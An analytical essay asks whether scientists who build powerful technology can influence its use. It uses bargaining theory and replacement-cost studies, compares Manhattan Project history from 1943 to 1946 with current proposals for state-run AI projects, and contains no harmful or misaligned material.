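# Replaceable experts: scientists' bargaining power in nuclear weapons and in AI

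## The argument and the background it needs

Can the people who build a powerful technology for a state decide how the state uses it, and if so for how long? Physicists faced this question in the 1940s, when the United States built the first atomic bombs, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face a version of it now. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Michael Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* compares today's AI scientists with the Manhattan Project scientists, who built the bomb during the Second World War and worried almost from the start about the destruction it would cause.

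One view is that insiders have a say only while they are hard to replace. On this account, nuclear scientists had a say for some years and then lost it, and AI researchers could lose theirs faster.

### Five premises

1. Insiders influence how an employer uses their work only if ignoring them costs the employer something.
2. The size of that cost depends on how scarce their expertise is.
3. In nuclear weapons the scarcity faded, because knowledge of the bomb spread and new laboratories trained successors to the first scientists.
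4. In AI the pool of able people is larger, and AI systems can do part of the research.
5. So AI researchers who dissent become dispensable sooner than the nuclear scientists did.

Premise 1 is about leverage, the ability to change an employer's decision because ignoring you would harm the employer. Much of that harm is replacement cost, meaning the money, time and quality an employer loses when a specialist leaves and someone or something else takes over. Leverage can get a specialist a say over terms, such as a good salary or a free choice of problems. The argument is about a say over use, meaning influence on what the finished product is for, which is harder to get. High pay for AI researchers shows that they are scarce today, but not that anyone lets them decide what a model is for.

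The claim about AI researchers is a conclusion, and the word "sooner" in it needs a point of comparison, which nuclear history roughly provides. Los Alamos, the first American nuclear weapons laboratory, opened in 1943, and the second opened at Livermore, California, in 1952, so for about nine years the state had no other weapons laboratory to take the work to.

Premise 1 is the easiest to doubt, since an employer may listen to its staff simply because they persuade it. Staff can also appeal to politicians and the public. After the war Leo Szilard, James Franck and other Manhattan Project scientists lectured, wrote essays and founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, despite the Army's preference for secrecy. An article on Portside credits them with rallying support for the Atomic Energy Act, which put the bomb programme under civilians. It describes them informing politicians and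 the public, and mentions no threat to stop work. A defender of the premise could answer that politicians listened because so few other people understood the bomb, in which case scarcity would have given the scientists influence even without such a threat.

A bomb also required more than expertise. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) sorts the prerequisites into scientific, engineering and political ones, and gives numerous examples of countries that failed to meet them. If a project is short of uranium or factories, a walkout by its physicists delays the project less than their rarity would suggest, because the shortage was already holding it up.

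Premise 4 joins two claims, and one could be true without the other. A large pool of able people lets a company replace one dissenter, or ten, but helps much less if most of its research staff leaves in the same week. AI that does the research would help even then, so it threatens collective action as well as the bargaining power of individuals.

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, reads the nuclear record less gloomily. It argues from the Manhattan Project that scientists "possess considerable influence and agency", and a moral responsibility to match. The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Scientists did influence whether the United States built a bomb at all. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to urge it. The five premises concern a later stage, when the technology exists and its builders want to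 limit it.

### The bomb's institutions and the AI companies

At the Los Alamos laboratory in the mountains of New Mexico, the Manhattan Project's scientists designed and assembled the first atomic bombs under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The University of California ran the laboratory on a government contract, and the Army provided the site and guarded it. In *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies credits the Army with creating the space in which the scientists could work.

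The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency created by the 1946 Act, took over from the Army in January 1947. Its five commissioners, appointed by the president, controlled the laboratories, the production plants and the supply of bomb material. The Act also set up a General Advisory Committee (GAC) of nine outside members, mostly scientists, to advise the commissioners on scientific and technical matters. Oppenheimer was its first chairman. The commissioners could overrule the committee, and the president could overrule the commissioners, so the committee's members could formally give their views but had no vote on decisions.

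Two kinds of weapon were at issue. A fission bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb, which people at the time called the Super, gets much of its energy from fusing light ones. The first hydrogen device the United States tested, in 1952, was several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Frontier AI companies, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as leading examples in late 2026, train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. These companies have shareholders and paying customers, and a researcher who falls out with one can apply to another, whereas a bomb designer who fell out with the AEC had no other American bomb-maker to join. The phrase "for a state" therefore fits AI researchers only loosely at present, but would fit much better if a government took over.

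### Proposals for a state-run AI project

In a state-run AI project, a government owns or directs the development of the most capable AI. Most proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast such a programme in 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, though not necessarily outright nationalisation. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where the government would vet them, monitor them constantly and restrict their freedom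 to leave. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but he also argues that a government project is the only sane option, chiefly because he thinks start-ups cannot protect their models from Chinese spies and should not control what amounts to a superweapon.

Aschenbrenner also writes that the researchers can still steer the technology because they are among the few who understand what they are building. On this view, their influence comes more from scarce foresight than from scarce skill. His own history of the bomb illustrates this, since officials did little after the 1939 letter until the full-scale effort began in December 1941. On his account, the scientists' influence declines when Washington catches up, whether or not anyone could replace them. Automation then reduces it further. In a footnote about chief executives using superintelligence to overthrow the government, he remarks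 that they would not even need their employees' cooperation, since AI would have taken over most of the staff's work by then.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) gave the idea official backing. The commission, which Congress created to study the relationship with China, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI as its first recommendation. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which moves orders to the front of suppliers' queues. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

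These two plans share a label but would affect researchers differently. Under contracts with several companies, those companies would still compete for staff, with the government as a very large customer. Aschenbrenner's merger would leave researchers with one employer.

Some on the American left want public ownership for other reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should seize the companies without compensating their owners, whom he accuses of holding a weapon of mass destruction.

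The opponents' objections also differ. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2025 paper that rivals would act against a US attempt to build a superweapon. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reports their prediction that a state bidding for sole dominance would invite sabotage from the others. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that if the government part-owned AI systems, officials rather than competition would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He applies the objection to "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes as well as to outright ownership.

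Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks what would make a centralised AGI project safer, without taking a side on whether the United States should bring AGI development under direct government control. Her design includes a channel for technical staff to dissent and a way for them to trigger an emergency pause. Staff would have these powers by rule, even if the project could replace all of them.

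### How far governments have gone by late 2026

As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government runs a project of this kind. The American government has developed closer ties with the companies, mostly through money and voluntary agreements.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy is to combine its seventeen national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform for research. The executive order likens the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Hamiltonian Journal points out that Genesis is a government-laboratory platform with no way to draw on the private sector's ability to build at scale. A commentary in the South China Morning Post says that the state owned the bomb project but is only a tenant in Genesis.

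Talk of government ownership of AI companies began in earnest in mid-2026. In June, Trump spoke favourably of making AI companies a "partnership", which Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, took as openness to partial government ownership. By early July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give US sovereign funds five per cent of their equity, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Accounts of Anthropic's involvement conflict. In June, Thierer cited reports of preliminary talks between officials and companies including Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. A month later, PYMNTS, a financial news site, reported in a headline that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake. A five per cent stake would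 not let the government choose which models a company trains or who may use them.

So far the US government has mostly threatened to coerce AI companies rather than done so. During a contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts. On 29 September leading AI executives signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models, weeks after he dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, class the accord as voluntary and note that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. The same team's *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* lists promised investigations into AI companies, chips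 and the industry's ties to the White House, but finds that the effect on policy is only starting to show.

China's government supports its AI companies, but the available evidence suggests it is not racing to build AGI. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in a joint report that state policy and capital support the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI used in factories, hospitals and government offices. Both accounts come from the American side, and neither rules out a secret programme.

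### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

American officials have embraced the comparison; Energy Secretary Chris Wright has spoken of "a new Manhattan Project". Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She grants one similarity, that a president who alone can order a nuclear launch and a chief executive who alone can release a powerful model both hold too much responsibility for one person. But a nuclear weapon causes harm directly, whereas the harm from AI comes later, when people misuse a company's released model at scale.

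Her objection changes what a "say over use" could mean. A president decided whether to use the bomb, far from the laboratory. Much of the use of AI is decided by customers whom the researchers never meet, and once a company publishes a model's weights, no employee can recall them. But the decision to release a model is made inside the company, close to the people who trained it. AI researchers may therefore have less influence than physicists over how their work is finally used, but a better chance of influencing the decision to release it.

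The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, criticizes the analogy on financial grounds. He argues that private fortunes and debt drive the AI race, and he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. If he is right, premise 1 leaves out half of the employer's calculation. A company or a government compares what it would lose by ignoring its scientists with what it would lose by doing what they ask, and in AI a request to stop could cost investors a fortune. Employers might therefore refuse such a request even from researchers as scarce as the physicists of 1945.

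## What gives a specialist bargaining power

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, offers a way to put numbers on the two losses in Tooze's comparison.

### Outside options and replacement cost

Suppose an employer has a project worth V if a particular specialist works on it. Each side has an outside option, the best it can get without an agreement. Hers, d(specialist), is usually the best other job she could take, counting everything she cares about, not only salary. The employer's, d(employer), is what the project would be worth without her, after paying whoever or whatever takes her place. Her replacement cost is V − d(employer).

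Subtract both outside options from V and what remains is the surplus, the amount the two sides gain between them by agreeing. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that a short list of conditions for a reasonable settlement leaves only one way to divide it. The settlement must maximise the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If they are bargaining over money, the product is largest when the gains are equal, so the specialist gets

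d(specialist) + ½ × (V − d(employer) − d(specialist))

Suppose the project is worth 100 with her and her outside option is worth 1. If the project would be worth 70 without her, the surplus is 100 − 70 − 1 = 29, and an even split gives her 1 + 14.5 = 15.5. If it would be worth 98 without her, the surplus is only 1 and she gets 1.5. Her work and her alternatives are the same in both cases, but she gets less in the second because the employer could manage better without her.

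Kudoh (2025), in *Labor Economics B*, adds that the two sides have a reason to negotiate only if their outside options total less than the value at stake. In the limiting case, the specialist is fully replaceable. Suppose an equally good successor would work for 1, which is also what the specialist could earn elsewhere. The employer's outside option is then 99 and the surplus is zero, so she gets 1 and the employer keeps 99 whether she stays or goes.

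The equal shares are an assumption. A more patient or skilful negotiator might get two thirds of the surplus instead of half, but the size of the surplus limits the gain. Miklánek, in *Game Theory*, gives the example of a worker who can make 30 euros an hour for a firm and has another offer at 10. The firm could instead hire someone who produces 15 and accepts 5, leaving it 10. The surplus is therefore 10, and an equal split gives her 15 euros an hour. Doubling her bargaining power relative to the firm's raises that to about 16.70. If the substitute produced 25 instead of 15, there would be no surplus and she would earn 10 however well she negotiated.

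### Why substitutes weaken each other

Nash's formula, as used here, covers one employer and one specialist. When there are several specialists, what each can demand depends on who else is available. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, covers that case. If the employer and the specialists joined the project one at a time, the amount each added to its value would depend on who had already joined. A person's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible joining orders.

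Suppose specialists have no outside income, and a project is worth 100 with at least one specialist, 70 with none, and nothing without the employer. The employer then loses 30 if no specialist stays. If there is only one specialist, she and the employer can join in two orders. If the employer joins first, the specialist raises the value from 70 to 100 and gets credit for 30. If the specialist joins first, she gets no credit because there is no project yet. Her average credit over the two orders is 15.

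With one specialist, the Shapley value and Nash's equal split always give the same division. In Manea's *Cooperative Games* (2016), two players with outside options p and q split a dollar, and both methods give the first player p + ½(1 − p − q).

If two specialists, Ann and Beth, can do exactly the same job, there are six possible orders of arrival. Ann gets credit for the 30 only when the employer arrives first and she arrives second. In every other order, either Beth is there before her or the employer has not arrived. Her average is 30/6 = 5, and so is Beth's. Together they get 10, less than the 15 that one indispensable specialist would get alone. If they bargain as a single unit, they are again indispensable and get 15 between them.

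The same reasoning works for any number n of interchangeable specialists. A specialist earns credit only if the employer arrives first and she arrives second. The chance that the employer is first among n + 1 arrivals is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that she is next among the n specialists is 1/n. Her value is therefore 30/(n(n + 1)).

| Interchangeable specialists | Each, bargaining alone | All of them, bargaining alone | All of them, acting as one |
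|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 15 |

Real competition can be harsher than this. If the employer needs only one specialist and lets Ann and Beth underbid each other, pay falls to their outside option, which here is zero. It is also hard for them to keep bargaining as one. While both refuse to work, the employer has only 70, so it gains by making Ann a separate offer. Her half of the 30 she would restore is 15, twice the 7.5 she would get by sticking with Beth. A substitute outside the group, such as an AI system that does the same work, reduces the 30 itself, so it weakens Ann and Beth even if they stay united.

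### What losing someone costs

Economists can learn little about replacement cost from ordinary resignations, since people often leave because a firm is already in trouble. They can learn more from sudden deaths, which are mostly unrelated to how the firm is doing.

In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used German social security records to study about 34,000 unexpected deaths of full-time workers at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. They left out anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, and compared each firm with a similar one where a similar worker had not died. The surviving colleagues' pay rose by about €187 in the following year, or two thirds of one per cent, whereas it would not have changed if firms could hire perfect replacements at no cost. Colleagues in the same broad occupation gained €224 and others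 €152, as one would expect if the loss of a substitute makes those who remain more valuable.

From these raises and the hiring that followed, Jäger and his co-authors estimated that replacing a worker costs between 1.5 and 2.8 years of salary, or 0.65 years if part of the extra pay was for longer hours. Surveys of firms' spending on recruitment and training usually put the cost at about one month's pay. The researchers think these surveys leave out, among other things, the time a newcomer needs to acquire tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on by working together and that documents do not capture. They also found that replacement costs were about twice as high where few local workers had the same occupation, although the pay differences behind that result were too noisy to be statistically significant.

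The typical worker who died had the equivalent of an apprenticeship rather than a frontier researcher's training, and the typical firm had 14 employees. When the dead worker was highly educated, the estimated effect on colleagues' pay was slightly negative, though far from precise. One possible reason is that highly skilled people make their colleagues more valuable, so losing one makes the others worth less to the firm.

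Research on the deaths of leading scientists supports that reading. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57. The co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent relative to that of similar researchers whose eminent collaborators lived, and it did not recover. The fall was about 12 per cent for co-authors who worked on the most closely related topics.

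A field can replace a star scientist more easily than the star's collaborators can. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined 452 deaths and counted papers in the narrow subfields where each scientist had been active. Papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to comparable subfields, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years these newcomers, most of whom came from other subfields, had made up the whole loss, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

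An employer's replacement cost lies between the two. A government that wants a weapon does not care whether a particular team recovers, as long as some team does the work. But it may care a lot about the five years, more than twice as long as Los Alamos took to build the first bombs. Replacement cost therefore depends on the deadline, and a specialist who is dispensable in peacetime can be very hard to do without in the middle of a race.

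*Team-specific capital and innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) linked American patents to tax records to study the effects of the deaths of 4,714 inventors aged 60 or younger. Eight years after a death, surviving co-inventors earned 4 per cent less than a comparison group, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15 per cent. Other inventors at the same employer were no worse off and patented slightly more. The researchers infer that inventors within a firm can substitute for each other, while a working partnership takes years to rebuild. They also cite the economist Fabian Waldinger's estimate that German researchers who lost a co-author of average quality when the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists published 13 per cent less in physics and 16.5 per cent less in chemistry.

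Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied 63 sudden deaths and 9,263 pairs of co-authors, and measured how similar the partners were by the journals in which each had published. Losing a collaborator lowered the quality of a survivor's work only if the two had close expertise. People with similar training are therefore not necessarily interchangeable, and some of them do better work because of each other.

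Suppose Ann and Beth are partners, and the employer loses 30 if either one leaves. Whichever of the three joins last completes the project and gets credit for the 30, so each averages 10 across all possible orders of joining. Ann and Beth together get 20, twice the 10 they would get if either could do the job alone. If they merged into one party, they would get only 15.

A death is an imperfect stand-in for a resignation. Someone who resigns can brief a successor, which lowers the cost of losing her, but she can also join a competitor and, as Jäger and his co-authors point out, recruit her old colleagues. The studies also look mostly at single departures, so they provide little evidence about what happens when half a laboratory leaves at once. The German estimates suggest only that each additional replacement costs somewhat more than the one before.

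### Fame, pay, moral authority and information

A famous scientist may have little leverage. In the study of 112 deaths, co-authors lost more if the star's work had been heavily cited, but no more if the star had commanded a lot of grant money, so they seem to have missed the star's ideas more than the patronage. Even then, the subfields recovered. A well-known person's resignation can still hurt an employer by embarrassing it or putting off recruits. But that harm comes from publicity, and it can be large even if a successor could do her work just as well.

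High pay is also an unreliable sign of bargaining power. Suppose the specialist could earn 20 elsewhere, and an equally good successor would also cost 20. The employer's outside option is then 80, so the surplus is zero and she earns 20. That is more than the 15.5 earned by the hard-to-replace specialist in the first example, yet the employer would lose nothing by letting her go. Her pay is high because many employers want people like her, but her leverage depends on what this employer would lose if she left.

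Moral authority works by changing what the employer wants. If a respected colleague convinces a director that a project is wrong and he cancels it, she has influenced him without threatening him with any loss. Access to information works differently. A clerk whom the employer could replace in a week may know something that would cause a scandal, and hiring another clerk does not remove that risk.

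### When a threat is credible

A threat sways an employer only if it is credible, meaning that the person making it would rather carry it out than back down once the employer has refused. In the first example, the specialist gets 15.5 if she stays and 1 if she leaves, so she would lose 14.5 by quitting. The employer would also lose 14.5, as its share would fall from 84.5 to 70. The specialist whose departure leaves the project worth 98 would lose only 0.5 by quitting, and so would her employer. When the two sides split the gain from her staying equally, the specialists who can hurt an employer most by quitting also lose the most themselves.

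An employer may therefore doubt that its best-paid scientists will resign over a principle. Their threat is more believable if they care more about the issue than the money, or if they have publicly promised to leave and would be ashamed to stay. A job offer also helps, but only to a limited extent. *The Nash bargaining solution in labor market analysis* (2022) points out that neither of the two standard game-theoretic foundations for Nash's formula is consistent with treating the parties' fallbacks as outside options, and constructs a foundation that suits labour markets.

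The difference shows up when the two sides take turns making offers. Suppose the project runs at 70 during a dispute and the specialist earns nothing until it is settled. They would then settle on pay of 15. An offer of 10 from another employer changes nothing, because both sides know she would not take it. An offer of 20 raises her pay to 20, because she would leave unless her employer matched it. In the simpler formula, by contrast, the offer of 10 would be enough to raise her pay to 20. Specialists who use weak outside offers to bargain for more pay may therefore be overestimating how much those offers help them.

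### From pay to use

Now suppose she wants the employer to give up one use of the finished product. The employer will agree only if that use is worth less to it than keeping her. Even if she took only her outside option of 1, the employer would be left with 99 minus the value of the use, against 70 without her, so the use must be worth less than 29. For the specialist whose loss would leave the employer with 98, the limit is 1. If the use is worth 40 to the employer, neither specialist can win the concession by offering a pay cut.

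A raise costs the employer exactly what the specialist gains, and the two sides can settle on any figure between their offers. Giving up a use of the technology may hurt the employer far more than losing any one specialist would, and there may be no halfway point, since a government either drops a bomb or does not. A government at war may value that use above anything its laboratory could withhold. Staff who could stop the whole project by leaving together can demand much more, because the employer's alternative without any of them may be worth almost nothing.

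A good market for her skills does not necessarily help her. If she could earn 15 elsewhere, her pay would rise to 22.5, but the surplus would shrink from 29 to 15. That would lower the limit on how valuable a use the employer would give up to keep her. She could restore the old limit only by accepting less than other employers would pay. When there is only one employer for her kind of work, her outside option falls, and the employer can keep her for less.

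It also matters who makes the decision. One alternative model that Jäger and his co-authors discuss is a version of "right to manage", in which a union bargains with a firm over wages and the firm then decides alone how many outsiders to hire. Workers can have a strong position in wage bargaining and still have no say in decisions that were not part of it. In a weapons programme, the laboratory director who fears losing a physicist may not be the official who decides where the weapon goes.

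A specialist is hardest to replace while the work is unfinished, but the question of how to use the result often comes up when it is done. If the finished product is worth as much without her as with her, there is no surplus left to bargain over. She could ask for a promise about its use while the employer still needs her, but she would need something like a contract or a law to enforce the promise once the employer no longer does.

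## What scarce expertise won the bomb scientists, 1943 to 1949

The physicists whom Oppenheimer tried to recruit in early 1943 asked for a promise in advance and got one in writing. It covered their status at the laboratory but did not address how the Army would use the bomb.

### Staying out of uniform

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the Los Alamos scientists to serve as commissioned officers, and Oppenheimer at first agreed. But Oppenheimer was short of people, because radar work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and plutonium work in Chicago had already taken many of the country's nuclear physicists. On 2 November 1942 he wrote to James Conant, a senior manager of wartime research, that nobody already on the project had the qualifications of three experimenters he wanted, including Robert Bacher of the MIT radar laboratory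 (Oppenheimer, 1942).

On 30 January 1943 Oppenheimer met Bacher and Isidor Rabi, the radar laboratory's deputy director, at a New York hotel. According to Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, Bacher recalled that he and Rabi were "horrified" to learn of the plan to put the scientists in uniform. They argued that military command would cause friction and that the scientists would lose their autonomy the first time a superior officer gave them an order. Oppenheimer passed this on to Conant and warned that the MIT men would stay away and others who had planned to come would reconsider.

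Groves and Conant replied on 25 February 1943 in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, which Oppenheimer was free to show to recruits. They promised that the laboratory would be strictly civilian for the first phase of the work. The staff would become officers once large-scale experiments with dangerous material began, no earlier than 1 January 1944, though no civilian would have to accept a commission. Bacher took the job and handed in a resignation effective the day the laboratory became military, as he confirmed in 1983 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Bacher's Interview*. The laboratory remained civilian after January 1944.

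The recruits were in a strong position. They had important war work elsewhere, they objected together, and they had not yet given Groves anything. Groves gave up little, since the Army still guarded the site and he kept executive charge of the whole project. Bacher believed that Groves never raised the matter again because he had come to agree that a military laboratory would not work. The recruits' leverage explains the February letter well, but Groves may have let the deadline pass because he had been persuaded.

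Even then, no single physicist was indispensable. Oppenheimer set out to recruit 33 physicists and got 15. Rabi stayed at MIT and helped as a consultant. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned over compartmentalisation, Groves's rule that people should know only what their own job required, and Groves kept the rule. About 1,600 young scientists served at Los Alamos as enlisted soldiers, according to *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official account of the period after August 1945. Many of them lived in barracks. The Army drafted these men, but it had to persuade physicists such as Bacher to come.

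### Two appeals over Japan

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, briefed his staff the next day. Seven of them, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote a reply within days.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 11 June 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control nuclear weapons. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan later, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved. Franck took the report to Washington for Stimson, but officials wrongly told him that Stimson was away,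 according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton forwarded the report with a critical covering note.

The Interim Committee had its own panel of four scientists: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they told the committee that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems. The committee sided with them on 21 June, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. So the government had scientists at least as eminent as Franck's group on its side. The panel did recommend telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used and inviting their suggestions. On 24 July Truman told Stalin only that the United States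 had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), Leo Szilard, one of the seven members of Franck's committee, and 69 co-signers from the Chicago laboratory asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wrote, he should weigh the moral responsibilities himself. The petition is dated 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test. Gest, who had signed a related version at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, later searched the National Archives and counted about 152 signers across three versions (*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*). None were from Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating the petition.

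Szilard gave the signed petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy for the production sites, who passed it to Groves. Groves had it delivered to Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad. Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file, and Gest found no sign that anyone ever told Truman what it said. An American aircraft dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. A War Department officer wrote in a May 1946 memorandum that the proper authorities had already settled the question by the time the petition arrived.

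Neither group threatened to stop work, so these failures do not prove that a threat would have failed. But the signers had little leverage, because the Chicago laboratory had finished its main wartime task and the reactors it had helped design at Hanford, in Washington State, had been making plutonium for months. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two later lists in the archives on which someone had marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important". Dannen thinks officials used the lists to retaliate against signers.

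A united refusal would have been hard to organise because the scientists disagreed. In a poll at Chicago, 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest, and 46 per cent wanted a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. Nichols added the two groups and reported that 61 per cent favoured military use. In 1960, *U.S. News and World Report* instead added the 46 per cent to those who preferred a demonstration in the United States, and reported that 72 per cent favoured demonstrating the bomb first.

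### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described a comparable loss of power in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his study of multinational companies, and called it the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a copper mine has to offer a foreign company generous terms, because the company brings money and skill and might find no copper. Once the mine is running, the company cannot move it. The government needs the company less and no longer worries that the mine will fail, so it raises taxes or takes over the mine.

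The physicists lost bargaining power once the bomb worked. In April 1943 Bacher and Rabi put the chance of having a bomb in time for the war at about fifty-fifty. Groves needed scientists to join a project that might fail, so he gave way on putting them in uniform. By mid-July 1945 he had a tested bomb and no longer needed their consent, and they could not take back the designs and plutonium they had already handed over.

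Vernon describes governments that go back on terms they have granted, but Groves kept his promise about uniforms and had never given the scientists a say over targets that he could later withdraw. Physicists also take their skill with them when they leave, including tacit knowledge that was never written down, whereas a mining company leaves its mine behind. If the United States had wanted only the bombs of August 1945, it could have ignored its physicists from then on. But it still needed people like them to build better bombs, and most were about to leave.

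### The exodus from Los Alamos

Oppenheimer stepped down as director in October 1945, and by 8 February 1946 all eight leaders of the wartime technical divisions had also left, including Bacher, Fermi and the theorist Hans Bethe. The new director, Norris Bradbury, planned for a staff about one third the wartime size. The number of senior theorists fell from 35 in 1945 to 8 in 1946 and had risen only to 14 by 1948, according to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of a dissertation on the hydrogen bomb.

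Most people had ordinary reasons to leave Los Alamos. Soldiers wanted to be civilians again, universities and companies were offering scientists higher pay, and the town ran short of water that winter. Some also objected to the work. Truslow and Smith describe a group, led by one of the laboratory's most senior members, that wanted to abandon the site and leave it as a monument, and others who wanted to do only peaceful research. Bradbury decided to continue developing weapons, and Groves approved.

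Scarcity again improved the terms the laboratory offered its scientists. It first waived wartime pay limits case by case and then, in February 1946, adopted a better salary scale. Few scientists liked the plan to test bombs against ships at Bikini Atoll that summer, so the laboratory offered premium wages and recruited across the country. About 150 of its staff worked on the operation, and the bombs performed as well as earlier ones of the same type. In May Bradbury announced that from September the laboratory would stop paying the fare home for people who left, and those who had been undecided made up their minds. Many of the people most likely to object had left, and Truslow and Smith considered those who stayed committed to the laboratory's success.

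The shortage slowed the weapons programme. Robert Osborne, a former weapon designer, blamed it for pushing the next test series, Sandstone, back from 1947 to 1948. In mid-1946 the country had only nine nuclear cores for implosion bombs, the Nagasaki type, though ageing reactors at Hanford also limited supply. Some of those who had left, including Bethe and Fermi, softened the loss by returning as consultants.

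Replacing the scientists caused real delay, but that gave them no say over the bomb's use. They left one by one, for different reasons, and no group offered to come back if the government changed its policy. At most, the shortage made officials consider what scientists would enjoy when planning the laboratory's programme. In February 1947 Oppenheimer, then chairman of the GAC, suggested to the committee that "a really brave reactor program" might attract new people to Los Alamos. At the same meeting the committee accepted that the country was committed to making atomic weapons.

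### Civilian control and the Atomic Energy Act

While Los Alamos was emptying, scientists fought over the law that would govern atomic energy. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which Groves and Conant also supported. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable, Oppenheimer with some misgivings, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected, according to *The May-Johnson Bill*. Their main complaint was that it gave the military too much power.

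The scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists that November, opened a Washington office with one secretary, and lobbied Congress. The League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations and the Farm Bureau supported them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman withdrew his support for May-Johnson, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. Groves objected that it gave the military too small a role and put the weapons in civilian custody. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

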